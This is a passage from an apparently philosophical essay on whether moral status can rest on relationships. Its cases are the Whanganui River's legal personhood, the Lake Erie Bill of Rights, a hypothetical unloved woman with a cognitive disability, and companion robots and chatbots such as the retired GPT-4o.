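Te Pou Tupua must act in the river's interests. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* reports a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health and a separate NZ$80 million in redress for the Crown's past conduct. The river also owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, and its guardians may not sell, give away or mortgage that land while it remains riverbed.

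The river's powers are narrower than its status as a legal person suggests. Parliament preserved existing private property rights and permits. The guardians own no water on the river's behalf, and a company that wants to take, dam or divert it doesn't need their consent. Officials working under certain other statutes must "recognise and provide for" the river's status, but only in ways consistent with those statutes' purposes. Genesis Energy, which runs the power scheme that diverts the headwaters, has a seat on Te Kōpuka.

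In a 2022 critique, Reynecke calls the arrangement "instrumentally hollow" and argues that legal personality let the Crown avoid the harder question of Māori sovereignty over the river. The limits on water support the first charge, though "hollow" seems too strong for a legal person that owns its bed, has a fund and can take part in decisions about itself. The second charge is harder to answer. Whanganui Iwi wanted recognition of their own authority over the river, but they got one of the two nominations to an office that speaks for it.

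Parliament could also repeal the Act by a simple majority, because it is not entrenched. Repeal would end the river's legal personality, abolish its guardians and make the riverbed saleable again. Parliament has already amended the Act in passing. On 10 July 2026, for example, a general statute about primary industries changed a line in section 17, which lists the purposes for which other laws treat the river as a public body. The change was minor, but it required no special procedure.

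A repeal would be much harder to justify than that amendment, because the 2014 deed would remain. The Crown apologised to Whanganui Iwi and settled their claims partly by agreeing to give the river this status. Legislators who removed it would break an agreement with people who are still there to object.

### Toledo votes for a lake

In August 2014, the same week the Crown signed the Whanganui deed, officials in Toledo, Ohio, told residents not to drink the tap water because pollution in Lake Erie had contaminated it with a toxin. The warning lasted nearly three days. In response, residents campaigned to give the lake rights in the city charter. They collected more than 10,000 signatures, and in February 2019 about 60% of the 16,215 people who voted approved the Lake Erie Bill of Rights.

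Under its main clause, the lake and its watershed "possess the right to exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". The city or any resident could sue to enforce this right. A business or government that violated it would be guilty of an offence and face the maximum fine allowed under state law. The measure was also meant to override conflicting state laws and federal permits.

The Drewes Farms Partnership, which spread fertiliser on fields in the watershed, sued the next day, and the State of Ohio joined the suit a few months later. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Turning the Tides* (2020) notes that an early court order kept the measure from ever taking effect. Judge Jack Zouhary of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio then struck down the whole measure in *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020), writing that this was "not a close call".

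His first reason was that the law was too vague. The American constitution requires laws to be clear enough that people can tell what they forbid, and Zouhary couldn't see how a prosecutor or jury would decide what stops a lake from flourishing. He thought that catching fish, dredging a riverbed, removing invasive species, pulling up weeds or planting corn might all break the law. He wrote that the drafters had avoided the hard choices about how to balance the environment against economic activity. He found the residents' rights to a clean environment and to local self-government equally vague.

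He also held that Toledo had exceeded its powers. An Ohio city may govern its internal affairs, but Lake Erie borders four states and two countries, and a city can't cancel state law to protect it. He suggested that Toledo could probably pass a valid law with careful drafting, and mentioned a restriction on phosphorus fertilisers in Madison, Wisconsin, that had survived a similar lawsuit.

None of these reasons concerns whether a lake can be wronged. Most voters had supported the measure a year earlier, so it did not fail because people had lost interest in the lake. Some of its language is no vaguer than New Zealand's, which refers to a river's "health and well-being". But New Zealand's Parliament set no fines for harming the river's well-being, left existing rights unchanged, and gave named people the job of working out what the words require, while Toledo left that job to whichever resident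 sued first. Toledo had also made no agreement with the farmers or the state whose conduct it wanted to change, so they had good reason to go to court.

### Rights for nature in 2025 and 2026

New Zealand has continued with its model. In January 2025 its Parliament voted unanimously to make Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast of the North Island, a legal person, again as part of a settlement with local iwi. Another Whanganui settlement, this one over land, followed in 2026. Parliament's *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill* has a clause on land whose legal description may include riverbed that Te Awa Tupua already owns, so its drafters worked around the river's title rather than trying to remove it.

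In July 2025 a narrow majority of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also backed recognizing nature as a subject of rights, in an advisory opinion on the climate emergency. An advisory opinion doesn't decide a dispute, but national courts in Latin America often take guidance from this court.

Ecuador's constitution has recognized rights of nature since 2008. In November 2025 President Daniel Noboa asked voters to approve an assembly that would write a new constitution, and environmental groups feared that the new text would drop or weaken those rights. Voters rejected the proposal, but they had many other reasons to do so, so the vote is poor evidence of what Ecuadorians think about rivers. It does show that even a constitutional right for nature can depend on a referendum about something else.

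Several U.S. states had already banned such laws. In July 2019, five months after Toledo's vote, Ohio's legislators used the state budget to deny nature and ecosystems standing in the state's trial courts. Florida stopped local governments from granting rights to nature in 2020. Idaho ruled out personhood for "environmental elements" in 2022, and Utah did the same for bodies of water, land, plants and animals in 2024. Better drafting won't help a town that wants to copy Toledo in a state with such a ban.

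### What carried the protection

The written purpose mattered most at Pathur, because it let a court carry out the founder's wishes after the worshippers had gone. But a written purpose isn't a complete safeguard. *Legal Interpretations from Ayodhya Verdict Part 7* includes a passage, which it attributes to the jurist B. K. Mukherjea, on why the state recognises these artificial persons. According to the passage, the state does so in the general interest of the community, and only on condition that it may change how the property is used once the purpose becomes "impracticable, useless or pernicious". Later people decide when that has happened. If everyone came to regard a purpose as useless, it would presumably lose its legal force soon afterwards.

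A purpose also needs somebody to act on it. The temple had a representative to bring its claim, and the Whanganui has two people whose job is to speak for it. But naming a guardian isn't enough, as India found with the Ganges and the Yamuna. In March 2017 the High Court in the state of Uttarakhand declared both rivers legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state didn't want the responsibility and appealed, arguing among other things that the guardians might be liable for flood damage. In July the Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

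The Whanganui's guardians have so far been more secure, probably because both sides negotiated for them. Unlike a founder's purpose or a guardian, the settlement also makes the river's protection a promise between two parties, so the Crown would still be bound if the Whanganui people's belief in the river as a living being weakened. But the Crown owes that duty to Whanganui Iwi, who could release the Crown from it. If Parliament repealed the Act with their consent, it would wrong nobody, unless they had been right that the river is a living being.

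## A human being nobody cares about: status that rests on relationships

Some human beings have nobody to speak for them, whereas the Whanganui River has two people whose job is to speak for it. An imaginary woman called Ellen, for example, has had a profound cognitive disability since birth. She is conscious, feels pain, enjoys music, and sometimes smiles back when someone smiles at her. She will never be able to speak or plan. Her parents are dead and she has no other family. The staff at the home where she lives do their work without growing fond of her, so nobody would grieve if she died.

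Most people think killing Ellen would be as wrong as killing anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this part of the commonsense view, on which all conscious human beings have full moral status and most animals don't. Philosophers have found that view very hard to justify. If full status requires sophisticated thought, then neither Ellen nor a baby has full status, though babies will usually develop such thought and Ellen won't. According to the encyclopedia's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, people who would give less weight to disabled patients' years of life when allocating health care don't deny that physically disabled people have equal moral status. But the status of people with cognitive disabilities has become intensely debated.

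Ellen has some moral status even if nobody cares about her. She can suffer, and if Korsgaard is right, people owe duties to any creature that can experience its own good. But a dog can suffer and experience its own good too. Explaining why Ellen has a higher status than a dog is much harder, and many of the proposed explanations make that higher status depend on other people.

### Why contractors would protect everyone

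Carruthers's contractualism initially excludes Ellen, as it does Astrid's cat, because only rational agents make the contract. Carruthers nevertheless thinks that these agents would give standing to every human being.

In his University of Maryland lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals*, Carruthers rejects two quick arguments for protecting a human being nobody cares about. The first is that Rawls's agents might choose rules on behalf of family lines, which would include every human being because all descend from rational agents. Carruthers replies that some agents might gamble on a rule that left the young and old unprotected, since not everyone has children or cares about their parents. The second is that the agents might protect themselves against senility and then, for consistency, protect others with similar mental powers. He replies that many people don't want the same protection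 for themselves once they are senile.

Carruthers begins his own case with the danger of drawing lines, in an argument from his book that Norcross (2000) quotes in *Three Approaches to the Ethical Status of Animals*. He argues that no sharp boundary separates a baby from an adult, an adult of low intelligence from someone with a severe cognitive disability, or an ordinary old person from a senile one. A rule that protected only rational agents would therefore be "inherently dangerous and open to abuse", because people might use it to deny protection to some rational people. Excluding chimpanzees doesn't carry this risk, he argues, because nobody would take seriously an argument that moved from excluding chimpanzees to excluding human beings.

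Carruthers also argues from social stability. Most people care about their babies and aged relatives as deeply as they care about anything, so many of them could not bring themselves to live by a rule that denied those relatives standing. He doesn't think the rules could protect relatives indirectly, the way they protect property, because people may damage property for a good reason if they pay for it. In his example, a Mercedes blocks someone in a mine shaft for five days. Rescuers could presumably wreck the car and compensate its owner, but no family would accept compensation for a grandfather.

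His last argument starts from the sympathy people naturally feel for anyone with a human form. Someone who learned to ignore that sympathy whenever babies or old people became inconvenient might become a "moral monster", able to ignore it for anyone.

All these arguments rest on facts about human psychology, and Carruthers knows that anthropologists could challenge them. Some societies have approved of killing infants and the old, yet remained stable. He answers that traditional beliefs kept those societies stable, and that modern people no longer have that option. He adds that these societies lived close to starvation, where people may let some die so that others survive, even if all have equal standing. He may be right about starvation, but by appealing to traditional beliefs he concedes that a culture with suitable beliefs could deny some human beings standing and remain stable. In such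 a culture, the contracting agents would lose one of their reasons for protecting everyone.

The stability argument by itself does little to protect Ellen, since she has no relatives to rebel on her behalf. Carruthers could still say that an exception for people nobody loves would be open to abuse. A dishonest guardian might claim that nobody cared about a patient, and any of us might outlive our friends. This is a sensible reason for a rule without exceptions, which would protect Ellen quite well.

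But it is a reason for other people's sake, and a reason to treat Ellen *as if* she had full moral status doesn't give her that status. Carruthers can object that this assumes moral standing can exist independently of the contract. On his theory, to have standing is just to be someone the agreed rules protect directly, whatever led the agents to agree on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics and defenders of contractualism disagree about whether arguments like his yield reasons to protect a person for her own sake. But even if Carruthers is right about what standing is, Ellen could lose hers if people's feelings changed enough.

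### Norcross's green-skinned children

Alastair Norcross doubts that the psychological claims are true. He says that people with severe cognitive disabilities already don't vote or go to university, and this has not led anyone to take those benefits away from other adults. One might answer that this is a difference in treatment, not in how much their interests count. Norcross replies that this distinction helps Carruthers only if ordinary people draw it. They probably do, at least roughly, since hardly anyone would confuse denying such a person a vote with denying that their life matters, so Norcross's objection is fairly weak.

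In his other objection, Norcross grants Carruthers's psychological claims. Suppose a new birth defect causes a severe cognitive disability of a familiar kind, turns the skin green, and prevents any emotional bond between parents and child. Green skin provides the sharp boundary that was missing before, so a rule that excluded these children would not endanger anyone else. Their parents would not find the rule unbearable either. The agents would then have no reason to give the green-skinned children standing, although they would have reason to give it to other children with exactly the same mental powers. Norcross thinks a theory that could make moral status depend on skin colour and being loved does not deserve to be taken seriously.

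Norcross anticipates the reply that his example would stop people from excluding the green-skinned children, because it shows so clearly that skin colour is irrelevant. He says Carruthers can't use this reply, because philosophers have given the same kind of argument about animals. If such arguments were persuasive enough to make it unsafe to exclude the children, they would also make it unsafe to exclude many animals.

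Carruthers can still appeal to the argument from sympathy. The green-skinned children have a human form, so strangers who learned to ignore their suffering might become callous toward other people. But Norcross could easily change the story so that the children didn't look human either. Carruthers would then have to say that their standing depends on their looks, which is no better than saying it depends on their skin color.

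Nobody loves Ellen, and her story shows how much of Carruthers's case depends on the love of relatives. Norcross makes a similar point against Bonnie Steinbock, a philosopher who suggests that people protect humans with severe disabilities partly because they think "That could be me". He answers that what outrages people "is a very fragile thing", and that the mistreatment of many groups in history outraged hardly anyone.

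### Belonging to the human species

It may seem simpler to say that Ellen has full moral status because she is human, which would still be true if everyone stopped caring about her. The American philosopher Carl Cohen defends a view of this kind. He thinks the capacity for moral judgment is an essential feature of humanity, not something to test for in each human being.

Norcross replies by imagining a trial in the afterlife. Four of the five male defendants, including Hitler and Stalin, are guilty of crimes against humanity. The fifth, Gandhi, is innocent. Saint Peter sends him to hell anyway, because guilt is normal for the men in this trial. Norcross argues that if a feature is important enough to decide how someone should be treated, it ought to matter whether that individual has it.

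The American philosopher Jeff McMahan adds the example of the Superchimps, chimpanzees to whom scientists have given sophisticated minds. If Superchimps came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, a sophisticated mind would be normal for the species, so on this view an ordinary chimpanzee would gain a higher status without changing. The gain doesn't depend on feelings or customs, so status based on species could be time-robust. But it would depend on facts about other members of the species, and it's hard to see why those should matter so much.

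### Some mother's child

Other philosophers think that relationships matter morally in themselves, not just because breaking them would cause unrest. The best known is Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has a severe cognitive disability. Her paper *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) replies to McMahan's claim that people with such disabilities have a lower moral status. She thinks being "some mother's child" is enough for full status. The relation is partly biological and partly social, since a child survives only if someone takes care of it.

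Ellen's status depends on how one reads this. If the relation is a fact about her origins, she can't lose it, because she will always have been her mother's daughter. That would make her status very secure, but one could ask why her origins matter, since a calf also has a mother. If the relation is instead a living bond of care, it ended when her parents died. Kittay also makes the important argument that the whole community should help parents care for a disabled child, but Ellen no longer has a parent who could ask for that help.

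Anderson holds that a being's moral claims depend on the relations it can have with us. To have rights against human beings, it must be able to adjust its behaviour to moral agents who adjust theirs to it, and it must belong to human society, as an animal can. A rat can't reach this kind of accommodation with most people, but it might with people who love rats. Ellen, who returns a smile, can probably do it with anyone patient enough. Whether she belongs to human society is less certain. If she belongs because she was born and lives in it, she still does. But if belonging means that others treat her as a member, a society could end her membership by ceasing to do so. Anderson also thinks that people have an interest in appearing dignified to the human community, as Ellen might when someone washes and dresses her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Anderson doesn't explain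 how this interest could lead to protections as strong as a right not to be killed.

The philosophers Cora Diamond and Alice Crary look to shared practices. Diamond thinks that practices such as naming babies, holding funerals and not eating the dead give the concept of a human being its moral meaning. Huth (2020), in *How to Recognize Animals’ Vulnerability*, objects that we can't infer how people ought to treat things from how they classify them. He also reports McMahan's reply to Diamond. People can coherently discuss whether a society might approve of eating human flesh, for example if it had great medical benefits, so the ban doesn't seem to be part of the concept. And if practices did determine what people are owed, a society that stopped giving people like Ellen names and funerals would gradually change what it owed them.

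### Learning to play the piano

In 2014, Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum proposed a theory that is relational in a subtler way. They also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that summarises it. They start from how people learn by doing. A beginner who slowly reads a few notes and presses the matching keys in order to learn the piano is doing an incomplete version of what a pianist does, not just playing badly. Likewise, a baby who plays a game of taking turns to smile, with a parent who is raising it to think for itself, is doing an incomplete version of following a rule.

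This works only if the carer can reasonably have the child's mental development as a goal and what the child does is a feasible step toward it. Ellen will never think for herself, so no carer could reasonably expect to reach that goal. But Jaworska and Tannenbaum say that a carer must aim at a person's flourishing, and that a human being's full flourishing includes sophisticated thought. The carer can therefore keep such thought as a standard and aim for the nearest thing Ellen can achieve. A dog can flourish fully without it, so its owner has no reason to hold it to that standard. This is how a dog and a baby with similar mental abilities can differ in moral status.

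Status depends on the *capacity* to take part in these activities. A squash match takes two, but a player still has the capacity to play when nobody else is at the club. Similarly, Ellen has the capacity to play the smiling game even if she has no carer, as long as someone could play it with her. She would therefore keep her status even if she lost everyone who loved her.

The theory has limits, which its proponents partly acknowledge. It supports a higher status than a dog's but doesn't guarantee full moral status. It covers many people with severe disabilities but not those who can't take part in even the simplest exchange. It also depends on the claim that Ellen's flourishing, unlike a dog's, includes a kind of thought she will never have. Someone who rejected Cohen's appeal to what is normal for human beings may well ask whether this claim makes the same appeal.

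### What a Martian would owe her

Moral status is supposed to bind strangers as well as parents. Most relational accounts face the objection that they can explain only agent-relative reasons, which apply to people in a certain position, such as parents, and not agent-neutral reasons, which apply to everyone. If Ellen's claims came from belonging to a human community, her neighbours would have a reason not to kill her, but a visiting Martian would not. If they came from being loved, they would bind only the people who loved her, and nobody does. A dog with a devoted family would be better protected than she is, and so might a machine that someone was attached to.

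McMahan concludes that only intrinsic properties can confer moral status. This is part of moral individualism, the view that how people may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, not on group membership. He accepts that special relationships give parents and friends real reasons, but he thinks these reasons are agent-relative. As a rough guide, he suggests that people owe animals whatever a morally sensitive Martian would owe a human being with comparable mental capacities.

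On McMahan's view, Ellen keeps her status when her family dies, because it never depended on them. Her parents had additional reasons to protect her, but those ended with their deaths. Her status is no higher than that of an animal with similar capacities, which is what most people find hard to accept about McMahan's theory.

Palacios-González (2015), in *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs*, shows that this has practical consequences. He criticises three ethicists who defend growing human organs in animals with both human and primate cells. They seem to measure moral status by mental capacities, but they overlook that some human beings are not persons by that standard either. Anyone who uses this measure to justify killing an ape for its organs has to say what protects a human being with the same capacities or fewer. In Ellen's case, it can't be the objections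 of relatives, because she has none.

### Delon's formula

Delon thinks that McMahan generalizes too quickly. McMahan gives good reasons to disregard some relations, such as race and, more controversially, species, but it doesn't follow that every relation is irrelevant. Delon calls the assumption that only intrinsic properties matter *intrinsicalism*, and he says that moral individualists usually take it for granted.

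One reason for making this assumption is a concern for consistency. If two individuals are alike in themselves, it seems arbitrary to treat one of them better. Delon answers by allowing relations into the supervenience formula behind the definition of time-robustness. Suppose that R is the only morally relevant relation. Then, for any two individuals *x* and *y*:

If N(*x*) = N(*y*) and M(*x*) ≠ M(*y*), then R(*x*) ≠ R(*y*).

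Here N stands for the non-moral properties that each individual has by itself, M for its moral properties, and R for how it stands in the relation. The formula means that if two individuals are exactly alike in themselves but people owe them different things, they must stand in different relations to something else. Suppose Joan and Ellen have the same mental capacities and are alike in every other intrinsic respect. Anyone who says that people owe more to Joan must identify a relevant relation that she has and Ellen lacks. If there is no such relation, the formula implies that people owe them the same.

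So a relational account can be as consistent as an individualist one. But the formula leaves open which relations are relevant. If R is being loved, the formula allows people to owe Joan more because she has a devoted sister. It even allows Norcross's green-skinned children to have a lower status than other children. Delon therefore still needs to show that the relations he chooses matter.

One of them is vulnerability, which is Delon's reason for saying people owe protection to farm animals. An exact copy of a fragile vase would be fragile anywhere, but two exact copies of a person could differ in vulnerability if only one had help. Delon thinks this vulnerability gives everyone, not just relatives, a reason to protect the one without help. If he is right, losing her family *strengthens* Ellen's claim, because nobody will now notice if the home underfeeds her.

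Delon's other source of status is reasonable partiality, the special concern that people may properly show to those close to them. Parents need help from schools, doctors and neighbours to raise children, so other people have a reason to support the parents, and Delon thinks they owe this support partly to the children. This is a good answer to the complaint that special relationships bind only the people in them. But it doesn't help Ellen, because there is no longer a relationship for anyone to support.

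McMahan could accept everything Delon says about vulnerability and still deny that it affects moral status. If one of two equals is drowning, a passer-by should help him, but he doesn't have a higher status than his friend on the bank. Ellen's isolation might likewise change what people must do for her without changing how much she matters. Delon disagrees because he thinks an individual's status consists of certain obligations that others have toward it, so new obligations of this kind change the status. They therefore disagree partly about how to use the word "status". McMahan's use of the word makes it easier to say that Ellen and a healthy woman with many friends matter equally, though he doesn't think they do.

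### People who have left society, or never joined it

In a later paper, *Relational nonhuman personhood*, Delon (2023) argues that being a person in the moral sense depends on having a place in a community. He borrows the philosopher Marya Schechtman's term "person-space" for the network of practices in which people raise, teach, love, employ and mourn one another. His account would make many domestic animals persons, because they too live in this network and need it to flourish.

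Delon says that hermits, who have withdrawn from relationships with others, are still persons because they grew up in person-space and remain entangled in it. The same reasoning applies to Ellen, whose parents raised her. Since the past can't change, no later loss of affection could take her status away.

But suppose Ellen's parents had abandoned her at birth, and she had grown up in an institution where people fed her but never played with her. Delon says people would still owe her what they owe to persons, "albeit for slightly different reasons". Life among other people would be good for her, even though she had never had it. He relies on a principle he calls Flourishing, under which a property or relation matters to an individual's status only if it helps determine what is good for that individual.

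This is a better reply than the one about hermits, but it changes the role of relationships. In this reply, people owe the abandoned Ellen company and care because she needs them. An individualist could say that her needs are part of her nature, and that Delon now agrees with McMahan. Delon answers that needs can't be separated from surroundings. A chimpanzee that grew up among people may need a sanctuary that a wild one doesn't. McMahan might reply that the two chimpanzees now differ internally. Whoever is right, Ellen needs care whether or not anyone wants to give it.

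### Losing recognition

Some philosophers, such as Derrick Darby, hold that nobody has moral rights independently of social recognition. This seems to imply that enslaved people in the American South had no rights that their owners could violate. Delon replies that part of society did recognise them, and that they were themselves fighting for wider recognition. This is true, but his reply makes their rights depend on having had allies or a voice, and Ellen has neither.

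From 1939 Nazi Germany killed disabled children and then adults from asylums, and by August 1941 doctors and officials had gassed about 70,000 people in the programme later known as T4. The forms used to select victims included a question about whether the patient had regular visitors. The people who ran the programme no longer recognised their victims' moral status, and the law no longer protected the victims in practice. If the victims' status had depended on recognition, the killers would have wronged none of them. Many victims had families who loved them, so one could say that some recognition remained, but this would not cover a patient whom nobody visited. It is very hard to believe that the doctors wronged her any less than a patient whose sister came to see her.

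Huth thinks recognition can fail because vulnerability belongs to the individual, but social "frames", a term from the philosopher Judith Butler, influence whether other people notice it. People may rush a pet rat to the vet and feel nothing for a rat in the sewer. Although Huth's claim that there is no vulnerability *per se* could suggest that frames create it, he insists that moral behaviour responds to an individual's vulnerability and not to the frame, and that a particular encounter can break the frame. For example, a new nurse might spend an hour with Ellen and discover something that was already true, that a noise the staff had always ignored meant she was in pain.

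## Companion robots and chatbots: status given by those who relate to them

The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh hold that people first respond to someone as a being who matters, and only afterwards "find" the properties that seem to justify the response. Most people would say instead that the nurse's duty to Ellen follows from a fact she has learned, that Ellen's noise means pain. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think this gets the order wrong. They have argued for their view since the early 2010s, often with robots in mind, and in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025) they restate it and answer their critics.

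They call the usual method the properties approach:

1. Anything with a certain feature, such as sentience, matters morally.
2. This robot has that feature.
3. So this robot matters morally.

They doubt that anyone can be sure of either premise. Philosophers disagree about which property belongs in the first, and those who name the same property may define it differently. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, gives the example of autonomy. One definition requires that a machine can change its state without directly responding to an interaction, while another also requires it to perceive its surroundings and learn from experience. The second premise is uncertain because nobody can directly observe whether another being is conscious. It is even harder to tell with a chatbot, which can write fluently about feelings whether or not it has any.

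Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also have a political reason, which is that people have used properties such as rationality to rank others as subhuman and then abuse them. This is true, but Gruen complained that people have used popularity and usefulness, which are relations, in the same way.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hold that an entity's moral standing depends on its relations with people and how they respond to it. Gunkel starts from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that meeting another person face to face puts us under an obligation before we know anything about them. Levinas had human beings in mind, but Gunkel thinks that "anything might take on a face". Coeckelbergh puts more weight on language and culture. He thinks that people help to create a robot's status when they call it "he" or "just a machine", somewhat as a registrar's words make a couple married.

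The relational accounts of Ellen's status mostly looked for a relation she could not easily lose. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accept that relations change, and hold that moral standing changes with them. If they are right, the ground premise is true of companion robots, because a robot gets its standing from people's responses and loses it when those responses stop.

### A chatbot that people missed

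In August 2025 OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, launched the model GPT-5 and withdrew an older one, GPT-4o. Users objected strongly. Some had become attached to the older model, which had a people-pleasing manner, and the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some subscribers had wanted the model back because they needed more time to move their creative work elsewhere and liked its "conversational style and warmth". The company had since improved its newer models' personality, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is weaker evidence that people had moved on than it looks. If OpenAI counted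 everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of them presumably had no subscription and could not have chosen the old model.

The retirement was also incomplete. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business and education customers still had GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until 3 April, and software developers could continue using it after that. Users kept their old conversations, but a newer model answered in them.

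All of OpenAI's stated reasons concern its users and its own priorities. It did owe the users something. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) reports that the makers of Replika, a companion app, changed its chatbots' personality in 2023 without asking users, and that a Harvard Business School study later found causal evidence that such changes had harmed users' mental health. But a duty to give attached people notice and time to adjust is an indirect duty regarding the model, and it ends when nobody is attached.

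On the relational view, people might have owed something to GPT-4o itself. In Gunkel's version, someone who had come to treat the model as a friend could have obligations to it, though it is less clear that an engineer who had never spoken to it that way would share them. In Coeckelbergh's version, moral status is a social fact, so one person's affection would not be enough. There would have to be a community in which it made sense to talk of wronging a chatbot. GPT-4o's most devoted users may have been such a community, but the rest of society probably wasn't.

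Suppose the last of these users settles in happily with a newer model, and nobody responds to GPT-4o as someone who matters any more, though it still runs unchanged on OpenAI's servers. On the relational view, any moral status it had would lapse, whereas on most other views its status would stay the same and people would at most have stopped recognising it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh count it as a strength of their approach that standing can change with social norms and cultural expectations. They could say that a past friendship leaves duties behind, much as Delon says of hermits, but they would then need to explain why those duties survive a change in everyone's responses.

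### Who decides what has a face

The relationalists Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to stop treating human beings as the measure of everything, but Sætra (2021) argues in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* that they still do so. He distinguishes the view that only human beings matter, or matter far more than anything else, from the view that other things can matter too but get their value from human beings. Relationalists reject the first view, but Sætra thinks they have adopted the second, because on their account a robot's standing comes entirely from how people perceive and treat it, regardless of what happens inside it.

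He supports this with Gunkel's criticism of Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who wants to protect social robots for people's sake. Gunkel objected that on her proposal "what ultimately matters is how 'we' see things", and Sætra says the same is true of Gunkel's view. The 2025 chapter tends to confirm this, since Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write there that what ultimately matters "is how we interact with these technologies and perceive them". Sætra doesn't think a human-centred theory is necessarily bad. But a robot whose standing comes from human perceptions can't keep it when those perceptions change.

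His second objection is that properties still matter, because how people relate to a thing depends on what it is like. He uses the example of Paro, a robotic seal. If only actual relationships count, someone who has grown fond of one Paro owes something to that one and nothing to an identical Paro in its box. If the potential for a relationship is enough, people owe something to every Paro, but the ability to form bonds with people is a property. GPT-4o is an even harder case, because the same model talked with all its users, and it isn't obvious whether a user's friend was the model or the character in one set of conversations.

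Some experimental evidence supports Sætra on this point. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a study of 1,163 people by Ali Ladak and colleagues, who found that people were more inclined to give an AI system moral consideration if it had a physical body, behaved helpfully, made its own decisions, or expressed emotion.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties. They think properties matter as they appear to people within a relationship, which is compatible with Ladak's result. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes moral standing depend on appearances, which companies can design. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to do this, such as making a companion remember birthdays, keep a stable personality, or seem to need rest. If a company removed these features in an update and users lost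 interest, then on Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's view the company would have ended the companion's moral standing by changing how it behaves.

People also grow attached to much simpler things. Sætra mentions the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in *Cast Away*, and a child's security blanket. If every such attachment creates moral standing, the theory has absurd results, and if only some do, somebody has to decide which.

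Barrow's main complaint is that relationalists can't tell us how to decide. He describes soldiers who gave their military robot, Boomer, a funeral and two medals. Someone who had never served with Boomer might see it as one of many identical machines. If standing depends on each person's relationship with the robot, both views are right, and an officer who has to choose between repairing Boomer and scrapping it gets no help. Barrow adds that human beings remain "judge and jury" over every robot's claim, which was Gunkel's own complaint about the properties approach. He also cites the philosopher Vincent Müller, who objected in 2021 that on a view like this "anything goes". Gunkel and Coeckelbergh take Müller to fear that without fixed criteria people will make inconsistent moral judgments in different contexts.

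The charge that "anything goes" is too strong, at least against Coeckelbergh. A social fact doesn't depend on what one individual wants, so a man can't make his volleyball a person by declaring it one. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also borrow the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott's definition of relativism, under which people must establish standards together and renew them repeatedly. That restrains individuals, but a community can still decline to renew a standard, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have no fixed criterion for calling that a mistake. Barrow sees a dilemma. If relationalists supply a criterion for telling better standards from worse ones, they are back to deciding in advance what counts, but without one they can't say which of two conflicting judgments to follow.

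Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's best answer is that the properties approach also depends on people, who chose sentience or rationality as the property that counts and who judge which beings have it. So when Sætra calls relationalism a camouflaged properties approach, they reply that the properties approach has always been camouflaged relationalism.

They are right that human beings make these judgments, but it doesn't follow that the judgments create moral status. When astronomers voted in 2006 for a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto, Pluto officially stopped being a planet, but its mass stayed the same. People can give moral status and take it away if it is like planethood, but can only judge it correctly or incorrectly if it is more like mass. Neither the fact that people make the judgments nor the difficulty of knowing what goes on in other minds settles which it is. That difficulty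 is a good reason to expect mistakes, but people can be mistaken about moral status only if there are facts about it to get wrong.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh themselves seem to need something of the kind when they discuss farming. They criticise industrial agriculture for treating animals as raw material, as a "what" instead of a "who". Yet if standing comes from how people respond, and everyone involved responds to a pig as raw material, it is hard to see what they have failed to respect. The natural reply is that the pig appeals to us whether or not we answer. That seems a better view, but it means the pig had a claim before anyone responded, and we can fairly ask what a pig has that a volleyball lacks.

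### Robots that only seem to feel

Flattery sets the relational view aside. He assumes that moral status requires sentience and that robots are not sentient, but he thinks people still have a reason to treat some of them well. Following Kant's argument about dogs, he reasons that if people regularly mistreat robots that look and act as though they could feel, they may become more likely to mistreat human beings.

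Flattery points out that the dog's suffering was never Kant's reason, so it isn't enough to object that dogs suffer and robots don't. The philosopher Paula Sweeney objects more convincingly that people *believe* dogs feel pain and robots don't, so they may keep the two habits separate.

Flattery answers that people's moral reactions often depend little on their beliefs. Darling had workshop participants play for about 45 minutes with Pleos, robotic baby dinosaurs, and then told them to destroy the toys. All of them refused, though none thought a Pleo could feel. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking Spot, a robot dog, to show how well it keeps its balance, and many viewers were upset on Spot's behalf.

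These examples show that people react to robots as if they could be hurt. They don't show that someone who overrides the reaction goes on to treat people worse, and Flattery knows of no study that shows this. The American Psychological Association concluded in 2020 that playing violent video games is associated with more aggression and less empathy, but other researchers disagree, and nobody has established a link with real violence. Flattery thinks studies of animal cruelty are more relevant because robots, like animals, have bodies. But as the Massachusetts court records showed, those studies don't establish that cruelty to animals causes violence either. If having a body matters, the video game studies are more relevant to chatbots, which have no bodies.

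With that caution, the argument gives a reason not to torment GPT-4o even if no one is attached to it. The reason would apply equally to a bored programmer who ran the model years after its last admirer had left, as long as its pleas still sounded like pleas to him. The argument gives much less reason to keep the model in ChatGPT, since a company can withdraw a product without being cruel to it. The reason not to torment the model would lapse if people stopped hearing a chatbot's begging as pleas and remained as kind to one another as before.

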